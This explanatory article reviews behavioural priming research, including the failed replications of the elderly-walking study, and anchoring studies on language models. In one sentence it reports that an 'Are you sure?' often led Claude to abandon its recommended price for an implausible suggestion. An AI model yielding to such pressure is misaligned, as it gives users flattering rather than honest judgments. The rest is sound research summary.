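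Repeating "the" or "to" has a clearly different effect on priming in models than in people, which suggests that models rely more on copying particular words, alongside whatever they have learned about structure. Pucci and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison led by Arabella Sinclair in which models were worse at predicting human priming when prime and target shared such words.

The reversed imbalance between the two datives is harder to interpret. Jumelet and colleagues found that the models preferred the prepositional form for most verbs, while in some studies of American English, people used the double-object form about twice as often as the prepositional one. If the rarer form primes more strongly in both people and models, the same rule would produce opposite imbalances.

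The models' preference could also be an artefact of the dataset. Zhou and colleagues found that models strongly favoured the prepositional form when the recipient was a noun but the double-object form when it was a pronoun, and Jumelet and colleagues used only nouns. The human and model imbalances were also calculated differently. When people choose between only two forms, any increase in one is an equal decrease in the other, so an imbalance can appear only against a neutral baseline or when researchers count other kinds of sentence. A fairer test would give people and models the same sentences, with both noun and pronoun recipients, and compare each prime with a neutral one.

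## The elderly-walking study and the failure of behavioural priming

Behavioural priming is the claim that a few incidental words can change how people act, which is a bolder claim than word or structural priming. The most famous evidence for it is an experiment that Bargh, Chen and Burrows published in 1996, in which students who had read words associated with old age walked more slowly down a corridor.

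### The corridor experiment

Students at New York University took what they thought was a language test, in which they made a four-word sentence from each of 30 sets of five jumbled words. One group's sets contained words such as "Florida", "bingo", "retired" and "wrinkle", and the other group's neutral words such as "thirsty" and "clean". The researchers left out any reference to slowness, so a slower walk would have to come from the stereotype of old people.

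When a student finished, the experimenter mentioned that the lift was down the hall. An accomplice sitting in the corridor then used a hidden stopwatch to time how long the student took to walk 9.75 metres. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 30 students each time.

| Experiment | Time after elderly words | Time after neutral words | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.28 s | 7.30 s | 1.04 |
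| Second | 8.20 s | 7.23 s | 0.79 |

The values of *d* come from Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a critical history of the study on a blog about replication in psychology. If walking times follow a bell curve, a *d* of 1.04 means the average student in the elderly-word group was slower than about 85% of the other group.

Bargh and colleagues also asked 19 other students whether they had noticed anything about the words. Only one saw a connection with old age, so the researchers concluded that the effect was unconscious. In their view, activating a stereotype activates the behaviour that goes with it.

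*The piranha problem* (2021), a paper on implausibly large effects, gives a reason to doubt the result. A 13% change in walking speed isn't huge, but people constantly encounter words and images that could have similar effects. The paper calculates that 100 such influences, acting independently, could easily multiply or divide someone's walking speed by 1.8. Either most of these influences are much weaker than 13%, or they somehow cancel out.

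### The replication in Brussels

In *Behavioral Priming*, Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment with 120 students in Brussels and timed their walking with infrared sensors. Students took an average of 6.27 seconds after reading words associated with old age and 6.39 seconds after neutral words. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the original finding.

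A second experiment tested whether experimenters' expectations could produce the original result. Ten experimenters each tested five students and knew which of them had read the elderly words. The researchers told half the experimenters that the students who had read them would walk more slowly, and the other half that they would walk faster. The experimenters also timed the students by hand, supposedly because the sensors were unreliable.

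| What experimenters expected | Timing method | After elderly words | After neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

The sensors detected slower walking only when experimenters expected it, so the experimenters had probably influenced the students. Expectations also distorted the stopwatch times, as experimenters who expected faster walking recorded a difference of 0.63 seconds that the sensors did not detect.

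This experiment had only 50 students, so its groups were as small as those in 1996. It also shows only how the original result could have arisen. Bargh and colleagues say that the experimenter who gave out the task prepared the packets beforehand and picked them at random, although Doyen and colleagues say that the 1996 paper reports no precautions to keep him from knowing each student's group. He could still have found out by glancing at a student's sheet, as Doyen and colleagues discovered in their own study. Their first experiment is more important because its failure to find an effect doesn't depend on what went wrong in 1996.

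### Bargh's replies

Bargh responded in a blog post that he later took down. According to Replication Index, he argued that the Brussels team had drawn students' attention to walking by telling them to go straight down the hall. Doyen and colleagues report only that they directed students to the end of the corridor, which is not very different from mentioning the lift.

Bargh also objected that the replication used an elderly word in all 30 items, which might have made the theme obvious and cancelled an unconscious effect. Students who had read those words chose a picture of an old person more often than chance when asked to guess the theme, which gives the objection some support. But the 1996 paper lists 28 elderly words for its 30 items.

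A third objection was that Belgian students might not associate old age with slowness. Doyen and colleagues had asked 80 people which adjectives they associated with old age and used the most common answers to adapt the word list. This doesn't prove that their participants thought of old people as slow, but Bargh and colleagues hadn't checked whether their participants in New York did either.

Bargh's best argument was that one failure should not outweigh dozens of successful studies of behavioural priming. That would be reasonable if journals published failures as readily as successes. But the published evidence on walking was already weak. A 1998 paper included two comparisons like Bargh's and found effects of only 0.25 and 0.29, neither significant. The paper was presented as a success because of a different result: students who also thought about a particular old person, the Dutch Queen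 Mother, walked faster.

Some of the early evidence was positive, and a 2011 study found a *d* of 0.70. Replication Index pooled 15 tests of elderly priming published by 2012 and estimated an effect of 0.42 after correcting for publication bias, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71. If the true effect were 0.42, an experiment with 30 people would have about a 20% chance of a significant result, and two such experiments would have about a 4% chance of both being significant.

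The Brussels team later ran another replication to address Bargh's criticisms, and that failed too. *Automaticity of social behavior*, FORRT's catalogue entry on the 1996 paper, lists another failed replication from 2011 by Hal Pashler and colleagues. When a journalist asked Bargh why he didn't repeat the experiment himself with better safeguards, he said he didn't think anyone would believe him.

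### Larger replications

Daniel Kahneman had praised this research in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In 2012 he wrote an open letter warning priming researchers that their field had become the "poster child for doubts about the integrity of psychological research" (National Geographic, *Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman calls for ‘daisy chain’ of psychology replications*, 2012). He proposed that laboratories check one another's results in a chain. Pashler told Scientific American (*Psychology Receives Challenge to Clean Up Its Act*) that several groups had already failed to reproduce well-known priming effects, despite using large enough samples.

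The chain of replications never happened, but independent researchers ran their own large studies. One of the biggest tested a 1998 finding that people did 13% better on a trivia test after being primed with "professor" than with "soccer hooligans". O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues (2018) coordinated 40 laboratories for their *Registered Replication Report*. The main analysis covered 4,493 participants from the 23 laboratories that met all the criteria, and found a difference of 0.14%.

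Mac Giolla and colleagues' review shows that the problem is widespread. The 52 failed replications by independent teams had an average *d* of 0.002, with a confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.03. Of the 18 replications that included an original author, 12 succeeded, and the average *d* was 0.40.

Defenders could say that the original researchers are better at these experiments, or that the effects depend on subtle details of the situation. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that more than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications, and it is unlikely that all of them lacked the skill. If the effects depended on the situation, they should also have varied across the independent studies, but the results varied no more than chance would produce. And 11 of the 12 successes were not preregistered, which left the researchers freer to choose how to analyse the data.

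A better objection is that sceptics may have chosen to replicate the least plausible findings. The independent studies covered only 35 of the hundreds of original findings in the literature, so they can't show that every form of behavioural priming is false.

### The meta-analyses that found an effect

The broader literature looks much more favourable. A 2016 meta-analysis led by Evan Weingarten found an average *d* of 0.35 across 352 effects. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found 0.37 across 351 studies and concluded that behavioural priming is real. However, its result depends heavily on which studies are counted and how publication bias is corrected for.

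| Analysis by Dai and colleagues | Average *d* |
|---|---|
| All studies, uncorrected | 0.37 |
| Unpublished effects only | 0.26 |
| Severe bias towards significant results in either direction | 0.27 |
| Supportive results 10,000 times likelier to appear | 0.14 |
| Severe bias towards significant results in the predicted direction | 0.03 |
| Preregistered studies only (13 effects) | 0.02 |

The 0.14 is the best evidence for the defence, because it suggests that results tended to be in the predicted direction even in studies where they weren't significant. Dai and colleagues also argue that 13 preregistered effects are too few to settle the question, and that journals may now prefer failed replications to successful ones.

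The correction that brings the average down to 0.03 depends on an assumption about how severe the bias was, so it doesn't prove that the effect is absent. But it models the more realistic kind of bias, because a researcher who predicts slow walking is unlikely to publish a significant finding of fast walking as a success. The preregistered results also agree with the independent replications.

The studies in this meta-analysis used primes ranging from money to religion, and their results varied widely. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) points out that the range of effects to expect in a new study therefore extends below zero. Even if the average effect is positive, it gives little reason to expect any particular prime to work.

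### How selective publication inflates an average

Suppose an experiment compares two groups of *n* people. The smallest effect that can be statistically significant is:

$$d_{\min} = t_{\text{crit}}\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Here $t_{\text{crit}}$ is the usual significance threshold, about 2.05 for two groups of 15, the group size in the 1996 experiments. The smallest significant effect is then 2.05 × √(2/15), or about 0.75. If journals publish only significant results from experiments of this size, every published effect will look large. The table gives approximate results for many such experiments.

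| True effect (*d*) | Share with a significant result in the predicted direction | Average *d* in those experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 8% | 0.94 |
| 0.4 | 18% | 0.98 |

The average significant result is almost the same whether the true effect is moderate or zero, so readers can infer very little about the true effect from it.

A literature can be misleading even if it includes some failures. Imagine 1,000 experiments on an effect that doesn't exist. About 25 will find a significant effect in the predicted direction, with an average of 0.91, and the other 975 will average about −0.02. If journals publish all 25 successes and 39 of the others, the average published effect will be:

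$$\frac{25 \times 0.91 + 39 \times (-0.02)}{64} \approx 0.34$$

This is close to the averages in the two meta-analyses, although the true effect is zero. But it takes 1,000 experiments to produce 64 published ones, and it is hard to believe that psychologists hid that many failures. There would be fewer failures to hide if they also tried several analyses of the same data and reported the one that worked, because each experiment would then be more likely to produce a false success.

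Kahneman eventually accepted this kind of explanation. Replication Index's *Reconstruction of a Train Wreck* (2017) examined 31 results from the chapter on priming in his book and estimated that a typical study had at most a 57% chance of finding a significant effect. All 31 were presented as successes, which would happen about once in 37 million times if each had a 57% chance.

In a comment on the post, Kahneman wrote that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies", meaning studies too small to detect a plausible effect reliably. He had been impressed that so many laboratories agreed, but he now saw their agreement as a sign that failed studies were missing from the published record. He noted the irony that his first paper with Amos Tversky had warned against trusting small samples.

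Kahneman still believed that actions could be primed, partly because semantic priming is real, but he no longer thought the effects could be so large. Semantic priming is an uncertain guide to behavioural priming because, as Pashler pointed out, it fades quickly in lexical decision tasks, while behavioural priming supposedly lasts much longer. Semantic priming is also easier to measure reliably. As *Priming of Social Distance* explains, each participant typically responds to many words in every condition, whereas each of Bargh's students provided a single walking time.

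### Failed effects as a test for language models

Testing a model for an effect that people don't show is a useful check for contamination. Many books and papers describe elderly priming as an established fact, so a model that reproduced it would probably have learned it from the literature rather than picked up a human tendency.

Some researchers still treat the original work as sound. *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, cites the 1996 paper among the "foundational studies" that justify looking for similar effects in AI. Papers like this can end up in the training data of later models.

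No published study appears to have given a language model Bargh's elderly words and tested for the corresponding behaviour. None of the five experiments that Bose completed involves behavioural priming. The closest evidence is in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, for which Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) gave GPT-3.5 questions from the Many Labs 2 replication project. They could analyse eight effects, four of which had failed to replicate in people. GPT-3.5 reproduced the original finding for only one of those four.

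Of the effects that failed to replicate, the one most like behavioural priming came from a study in which people read that a natural event was either structured or random, and then said how willing they were to pursue a goal. The original *d* was 0.49, but the human replication found −0.02, and GPT-3.5 produced a statistically non-significant 0.06. GPT-3.5 evidently didn't reproduce every published claim, though its training data may have contained little text about this one.

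The effect GPT-3.5 did reproduce concerned a choice between two parents in a custody case, one average and the other with both very good and very bad qualities. The original study found that people's preferences depended on whether they were asked to award custody or deny it. The effect size (*d*) was 0.35 in the original study, −0.13 in the human replication and 2.11 for GPT-3.5. We would expect this pattern from a model that had learned the literature, but the wording of the question could also have caused it. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) notes that models sometimes produce significant effects even where the original studies found none.

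Other researchers have given models primes related to cooperation. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), model agents played a game in which they could contribute money to a shared pot. They contributed about 65% of their money after sentences about "unity", and the researchers concluded that the effect of such sentences on people carried over to models. In another test, the researchers called the game either "Teamwork" or "Taxation", and the effect faded over several rounds. They took this as evidence that the models were not just repeating past literature. But a player can infer from the name "Teamwork" how to approach the game, so a response to it may not be behavioural priming.

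Elderly priming would be difficult to test directly in a language model, which can't walk. Asking it how fast a character walks would mostly test whether it associates "old" with "slow", which is ordinary semantic priming. Professor priming would be easier to test, since a model can answer trivia questions. But a higher score after "professor" might only mean that the model treated the word as an instruction to sound knowledgeable. An unchanged score would be ambiguous too, because recent models have probably learned from accounts of the failed replications.

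## The first anchoring tests on GPT models and why they disagreed

Most researchers who tested GPT models for anchoring between 2022 and 2024 found it, but one team found none in GPT-3. The studies gave the models very different tasks, which explains much of the disagreement.

### Misleading code

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, used anchoring to look for mistakes in two models that write code, OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen. Each of the 164 programming problems described a function for the model to write. Before each problem, they placed a flawed version of the function, which began with the first few lines of a correct solution and then went wrong, for example by printing its inputs. The model then saw the real problem with the same correct lines and had to finish the function.

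The flawed code reduced the share of Codex's programs that worked by 10 to 31 percentage points when the prompt included at least one correct line, but made almost no difference when it included none. Codex also reused the faulty loop in 32% to 61% of its solutions when it had at least one correct line to start from. Many of these solutions copied the flawed function exactly, but others combined the loop with correct code, and a few of those worked.

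This resembles starting from an anchor and adjusting too little, though a block of code is an anchor only by analogy. Copying the code may also be a reasonable guess for a model trained to predict what comes next in a file. Jones and Steinhardt acknowledge that predicting likely code can conflict with what the user wants.

They also ran a test with numbers, using an early version of GPT-3 and 14 of Jacowitz and Kahneman's 15 questions. A typical prompt stated that the Mississippi is longer than 1,000 miles and then asked for its length. The anchors were 20% or 50% above or below the true value, which made 56 prompts. GPT-3 answered 23 of them with gibberish. Of the other 33 answers, 20 moved towards the anchor, 6 moved away and 7 stayed the same. But 67% of the updated estimates matched the anchor exactly, so GPT-3 often seems to have just copied the number, even though a river longer than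 1,000 miles can't be exactly 1,000 miles long.

### Strings of symbols

Shaki and colleagues found word priming in a later version of GPT-3, but no anchoring. They expected the model to recall the answers to the usual questions, such as the number of countries in Africa, which would leave the anchor nothing to influence. They therefore asked for the length of a random string of symbols, which GPT-3 could estimate but not recall.

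Each prompt was a piece of code for GPT-3 to complete. The first line set a variable called "a" to the anchor, and in the second, GPT-3 had to give the length of a string of 40 to 60 symbols. Low anchors ranged from 10 to 29 and high ones from 71 to 90. For each of the 21 possible lengths, the researchers ran 20 prompts with low anchors and 20 with high ones, or 840 in total, and recorded GPT-3's most probable answer. They repeated this with two anchors instead of one, and then with solved examples, in which the anchor was the correct length of another string.

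| What came before the question | Average estimate, low anchors | Average estimate, high anchors | Approximate index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unrelated number | 41.5 | 41.3 | 0.00 |
| Two unrelated numbers | 41.1 | 39.9 | −0.02 |
| One solved example | 45.8 | 42.0 | −0.06 |
| Two solved examples | 48.9 | 46.3 | −0.04 |

The indices here use averages, on the assumption that the low anchors averaged 19.5 and the high anchors 80.5. All the differences except the first were statistically significant, but in the opposite direction to an anchoring effect.

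The first two results are what one would expect from people. GPT-3 did not have to compare the string's length with the anchor, which belonged to a different variable. Numbers that are merely present, like the one in a restaurant's name, have almost no effect on people either. The solved examples are harder to interpret. A long example might make the next string seem short by comparison, much as a higher anchor for the Antarctic's temperature led people to give lower estimates for Hawaii, but Shaki and colleagues did not test this.

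Their method recorded only the most probable answer, so it could also hide a small effect. If an anchor made 45 more likely but 40 was still the most probable, the recorded estimate would not change.

### A bartender's books

*Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (Suri, Slater and colleagues, 2023) reported a test much closer to the standard human task. The researchers asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to think of a random number between 10 and 20, or between 100 and 200. ChatGPT then had to say whether John, a bartender in Memphis, owned more or fewer books than that number, and estimate how many he owned. The researchers ran each version 30 times, each in a new chat, and gave 60 people nearly the same task.

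| | Average estimate, range 10–20 | Average estimate, range 100–200 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20.8 | 106.0 |
| People | 22.5 | 80.5 |

Assuming the chosen numbers averaged 15 and 150, the anchoring index was about 0.63 for ChatGPT and 0.43 for people. Ten runs with GPT-4 gave similar averages, 22 and 94.

The effect is large, but the question gave ChatGPT very little other information. John doesn't exist, and the researchers chose his job and city partly because the alternatives led ChatGPT to bring in outside details. When they tried Boston, for example, it mentioned the city's many universities. The anchors were also less random than numbers from a wheel of fortune. ChatGPT chose the exact number, but the researchers chose the range, and a question about 100 to 200 books suggests a larger collection than one about 10 to 20.

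Suri and colleagues argue that ChatGPT has no mental effort to save, so patterns in language may be enough to produce anchoring, and may partly explain it in people too. That is possible, but a model that took the range as a hint would have given similar answers.

### Forecasts and other people's predictions

Financial forecasts are a more practical test, since a model can't know future prices. In *Human bias in AI models?* (2024), Jeremy Nguyen used five financial questions and tried two ways of reducing anchoring, which were asking the model to reason step by step and telling it to ignore the previous conversation. Neither worked consistently across models, according to *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024). Lou and Sun then ran a larger test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

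Lou and Sun used 62 questions from a game called Play the Future, in which people predict everyday events. One question asked for the temperature in Ottawa on Sunday afternoon. The control prompt gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F. A second prompt added the line "Tom from PTF's prediction: 60°F", and a third instead added a similar line giving Sally's prediction of 76°F. The researchers ran every prompt 30 times on each model.

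Twelve questions had predictions like these as anchors, and 42 had facts, such as a share's highest and lowest price the previous Tuesday. Lou and Sun describe the other eight as having irrelevant hints, but they mean that the background fact is irrelevant, not the anchor. In their example, the question is how many upvotes a forum post will get, and the anchors are the lowest and highest counts for the last ten posts. Those anchors are highly informative, so this group doesn't test how the models respond to irrelevant ones.

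GPT-4's average anchoring index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people in an earlier study of the same questions. The index differed greatly between the two main kinds of anchor. It was about 0.25 for facts and 0.88 for predictions, based on the paper's average answers, so GPT-4 nearly adopted whichever prediction it saw.

Lou and Sun tried four changes to the prompt to reduce the influence of the predictions. The table shows the average index for the 12 questions, again calculated from the average answers.

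| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Reason step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| State general principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflect on the answer and correct it | 0.87 | 0.80 |

None of them helped much, and the index for GPT-4o was higher when the model was told to ignore the prediction. But that instruction was poorly written. The full prompt, which Lou and Sun printed in a 2025 version of the paper, said that the hints contained an answer from "a PTF expert" and asked the model to ignore it. The original prompt had not called the source an expert. The new one then listed the background fact and the prediction together, without saying which was which, and asked for a guess based on the information provided. A clearer instruction might have worked.

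Showing GPT-4 both predictions at once brought its answers back close to the control answers on eight of the 12 questions. Lou and Sun therefore recommend gathering hints from several angles. On those eight questions, however, one prediction was above the control answer and the other below it, so a model that answered midway between the two would end up near the control answer anyway. On another question, GPT-4 answered 16 without a prediction and 22 with both.

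### How the designs differ

| Study | Model | Anchor | Could the model know the answer? | How researchers read the answer | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Steinhardt, number test | GPT-3 | True upper or lower limit | Yes, these were real facts | One written answer per prompt | Share of answers that moved towards the anchor |
| Shaki and colleagues | GPT-3 | Unrelated number, or the length of another string | No, but it could estimate from the string | Most probable answer | Difference in average estimates |
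| Suri and colleagues | GPT-3.5, a few runs on GPT-4 | "Random" number from a low or high range | No, the person was invented | 30 sampled answers per condition | Difference in average estimates |
| Nguyen | Several | Number given before a forecast | No, these were forecasts | Written answers | Shift in the forecast |
| Lou and Sun | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | Related fact or someone's prediction | Rarely, though the events dated from 2018 | 30 sampled answers per condition | Difference in average answers, anchoring index |

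A model's knowledge alone can determine the result. A model with complete confidence in the answer will give it after either anchor and score 0, even if it would anchor strongly on an unfamiliar question. Park and colleagues had a similar problem when they gave psychology experiments to a GPT model, which often gave nearly the same answer in every condition. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) later linked anchoring to the model's confidence, which is not the same as its accuracy.

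The source of the number matters too. If a judge's own errors and the source's errors are independent and follow bell curves, the best way to combine the two estimates gives this index:

$$\text{rational index} = \frac{u^2}{u^2 + s^2}$$

Here $u$ is the judge's typical error without the anchor, and $s$ is the typical error of the anchor's source. If the judge knows the answer, $u$ is 0, so the index should be 0. If the anchor is a random number, $s$ is very large, so the index should be close to 0 however little the judge knows. But if Tom's forecasts are as accurate as the judge's, the index should be 0.5.

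GPT-4's index of 0.88 would therefore be rational if the predictions were typically a little over a third as far from the truth as its own guesses. Nothing in the original prompt suggested that Tom or Sally was that accurate, so GPT-4 probably gave their predictions too much weight. But nobody can say how much too much without knowing how accurate such predictions are. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, similarly argues that people who follow AI advice aren't biased just because the advice turns out to be wrong.

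A model may also give way to pressure from the user, which can look like anchoring. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), a single "Are you sure?" often led Claude to drop its own recommended price for a suggested one, even when the suggestion was implausible.

The opposite findings on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are compatible because the experiments differed. Shaki and colleagues gave GPT-3 a string it could use to estimate the answer, along with an unrelated number. Suri and colleagues gave ChatGPT almost no evidence and made it consider a number as a possible answer. Researchers could test this explanation directly by asking the same model whether the string was longer or shorter than a random number before asking for its length.

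### Why repeated samples are not participants

Suri and colleagues compared 30 answers from ChatGPT with answers from 30 people in each condition, and used the same statistical test for both. For two groups of *n* answers, the test statistic is:

$$t = d\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

ChatGPT's *d* was about 2.3, which gives a *t* of 8.8. With 3,000 runs per condition and the same *d*, *t* would be about 88. The result would look far more certain, but it would still concern one model and one question about a bartender.

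Testing more people shows whether an effect holds across people, because they differ in what they know about bartenders and books. When a model is run thirty times on the same prompt, its answers differ only because the software picks tokens at random. More runs measure the model's response to that prompt more precisely, but they can't show whether it would respond similarly to other questions.

Repeating a question doesn't always add precision. In 78 of 108 control tests on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Lou and Sun got virtually the same answer all 30 times.

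Lou and Sun also concluded that stronger models are more consistently biased, because GPT-3.5 produced nine of the 11 shifts in the wrong direction. In a published review of the paper, Aksoy (2025) objected that less variable answers show consistency, not greater bias. The sizes of the shifts support this objection, because GPT-3.5 moved further towards the anchors than GPT-4 on about two thirds of the questions with factual anchors. Aksoy also criticised the dozens of significance tests, which Lou and Sun had not corrected for the false positives that so many tests would produce.

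Shaki and colleagues recognised the problem and described GPT-3 as a single participant. They varied their prompts to get more data, but all four versions used the same task. To find out how strongly a model anchors in general, researchers need many different questions and should count each question, rather than each run, as one observation. By that count, Suri and colleagues had a sample of one, Nguyen five, Jones and Steinhardt 14, and Lou and Sun 62.

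## SynAnchors and the anchoring of current models

Huang and colleagues released SynAnchors, a benchmark of 100 questions, in 2025 and revised it in 2026. Sixty of the questions use the standard two-step task, and the other 40 put an irrelevant number before an ordinary question. For example, a prompt might mention that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then ask how much a pelican weighs in kilograms.

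The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 drafted the questions from human examples. People then chose questions whose answers they expected models not to know, and looked those answers up. One question is how much water the world's commercial avocado growers use in a year. The answer is 6.9 billion cubic metres, and the anchors are 3.65 billion and 10.85 billion. Others call for a personal judgement, such as how much the model would pay for a cinema ticket.

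The researchers asked each two-step question 100 times with each anchor. They counted a question as anchored if the two sets of answers differed statistically significantly and the anchoring index, ignoring its sign, was above 0.4. They asked the other questions 100 times with the irrelevant number and 100 times without it, and calculated:

$$\text{relative error} = \text{mean of } \left|\frac{\text{answer with number} - \text{answer without number}}{\text{answer without number}}\right|$$

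These questions counted as anchored if the difference was significant and the relative error was above 0.2. For both kinds, the researchers discarded the highest and lowest 15% of answers, treated scores above 1 as 1, and left out any question with fewer than 30 usable answers.

### Results for eleven models

The models date from 2024 and 2025. The number of two-step questions scored is worked out from the paper's percentages.

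| Model | Two-step questions scored | Average index | Two-step questions anchored | Irrelevant-number questions anchored | All questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2 | 0.500 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44 | 0.618 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 29 | 0.590 | 58.6% | 36.8% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60 | 0.463 | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 54 | 0.606 | 63.0% | 34.2% | 51.1% |
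| Falcon3 7B | 26 | 0.389 | 38.5% | 45.0% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60 | 0.475 | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning on | 60 | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |

The overall range is therefore 22% to 61%, but the top figure provides almost no information about the standard anchoring task. The smallest model gave enough usable answers to only two of the 60 two-step questions, so nearly all of its score comes from questions with irrelevant numbers.

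The larger models generally anchored less. GPT-4o, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 had average indices below the 0.4 to 0.6 that Huang and colleagues give as typical of people. The two reasoning models did best, but their lead over GPT-4o was only two to five questions in 100. That is weak evidence that reasoning helps, especially as the models differ in many other ways.

A question that doesn't count as anchored may still show an effect. One of the four questions in Many Labs was about the distance from San Francisco to New York. Its index of only 0.25 would fall below the threshold, even though the anchors clearly influenced people's answers.

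### What the scores count as anchoring

The scoring also ignores the direction in which answers move. The table below uses invented answers and treats each difference as statistically significant.

| Question | Answers | Score | Anchored under the rules? | Moved towards the anchor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avocado water | 5 after low anchor, 8 after high | 0.42 | Yes | Yes |
| Avocado water | 8 after low anchor, 5 after high | 0.42 | Yes | No |
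| Pelican's weight | 6 kg without the number 114, 8 kg with it | 0.33 | Yes | Yes |
| Pelican's weight | 6 kg without the number 114, 4 kg with it | 0.33 | Yes | No |

In the second row, the index is (5 − 8)/(10.85 − 3.65), or −0.42, but taking the absolute value makes it 0.42. A model that gave the first pair of answers to half the questions and the second pair to the other half would have an average index of 0.42, even though its answers showed no overall tendency to follow the anchors. Huang and colleagues took absolute values because a few questions produced negative indices. If only a few did, the averages for the two-step questions are probably close to correct.

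Relative error is a bigger problem because it also counts random variation. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 20% of their average after trimming, two answers to the same prompt will differ by about 23% on average, which is above the 0.2 threshold. Only the significance test would then prevent the question from counting as anchored, and discarding extreme answers makes that test too lenient. If the answers follow a bell curve, an ordinary *t*-test comparing the middle 70% of two groups will find a significant difference about 20% of the time when there is none, instead of the intended 5%.

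The two-step questions have the same weakness as Jacowitz and Kahneman's, in that the models aren't told the anchors are random. The anchors range from half to twice the true value, so a model that used them as hints would often get closer to the truth. The results are therefore poor evidence that the models are wrong to follow the anchors.

### Attempts to reduce anchoring

Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two of the smaller models. The table shows the share of questions that counted as anchored.

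| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B, two-step | Llama 3.1 8B, irrelevant number | Qwen2.5 7B, two-step | Qwen2.5 7B, irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 29.0% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Ask for careful thought | 38.3% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Add a background fact | 43.3% | 62.2% | 38.3% | 42.5% |
| Ask for a better answer | 36.7% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Train on unanchored answers | 38.3% | 25.0% | 43.3% | 27.5% |
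| Set independent criteria, then rethink | 19.0% | 33.3% | 34.5% | 50.0% |

The last remedy was the most effective on two-step questions. It was an instruction to consider how the model would judge the quantity without a reference value, and then to answer again. This resembles advice for people to think of reasons why an anchor might be wrong. But it also increased the share of irrelevant-number questions that counted as anchored. It may have made the models focus more on the number, or made their answers more variable, which relative error can't distinguish from anchoring.

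Background facts may have backfired for a similar reason. For a question about plastic packaging, the paper gives the example that the UK has about 27.8 million households, which adds another number to the prompt. The training results are also hard to judge because the researchers retested only some questions and kept the original results for those used in training, which limited how much the overall figures could improve.

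They also tried DoLa, which adjusts a model's output by comparing an early layer of the network with the last one. It slightly reduced the average index on two-step questions. The researchers' tests of the models' internal activity had suggested that the anchor acts mainly in early layers.

### Random numbers and reliable sources in newer models

In November 2026, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* reported a preregistered anchoring test on newer models. The study kept 36 of the 60 two-step questions from SynAnchors. It excluded the other 24 because 19 had no factual answer, three were ambiguous and two had questionable answers. The main test used 30 of the 36 kept questions and 20 new ones.

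Each question appeared without an anchor and with the same two anchors presented either as random or as coming from a "reliable reference source". The anchors were 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. The study used the log anchoring index, which, unlike the SynAnchors score, keeps its sign. It then calculated how much more a model followed the reliable source:

$$\text{source selectivity} = \text{log index}_{\text{reliable source}} - \text{log index}_{\text{random number}}$$

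Suppose the true value is 300, so the anchors are 200 and 450. If a model answers 290 and 310 when the anchors are random numbers, its log index is about 0.08. If it answers 240 and 400 when they come from the reliable source, its log index is 0.63 and its source selectivity is 0.55. A selectivity of 0 is harder to interpret, because a model could get it by ignoring both sources or by following both equally.

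The models responded very differently:

- **Qwen3-8B**, a small open model with its reasoning turned off, had an average log index of 0.946 for random numbers. Its estimates after the high number were typically more than twice those after the low one.
- **gpt-oss-120b** had an average of 0.039, which means that its estimates after the high number were only about 3% higher.
- **Claude Sonnet 5.5** had a small average index, and the test found no statistically significant anchoring to random numbers.
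- **GPT-6.1** also had a small average index, but it knew too many of the answers in a preliminary round, so the study dropped its planned significance tests for anchoring.
- **Gemini 3.8 Flash**, tested at low and high reasoning settings, also knew too many of the answers at both settings, and the study dropped those tests too.

Qwen3-8B's result is strong evidence of a bias, because the prompt said that the numbers were random. The model followed these numbers so closely that it could hardly follow a reliable source much more, which limits how much source selectivity it could show.

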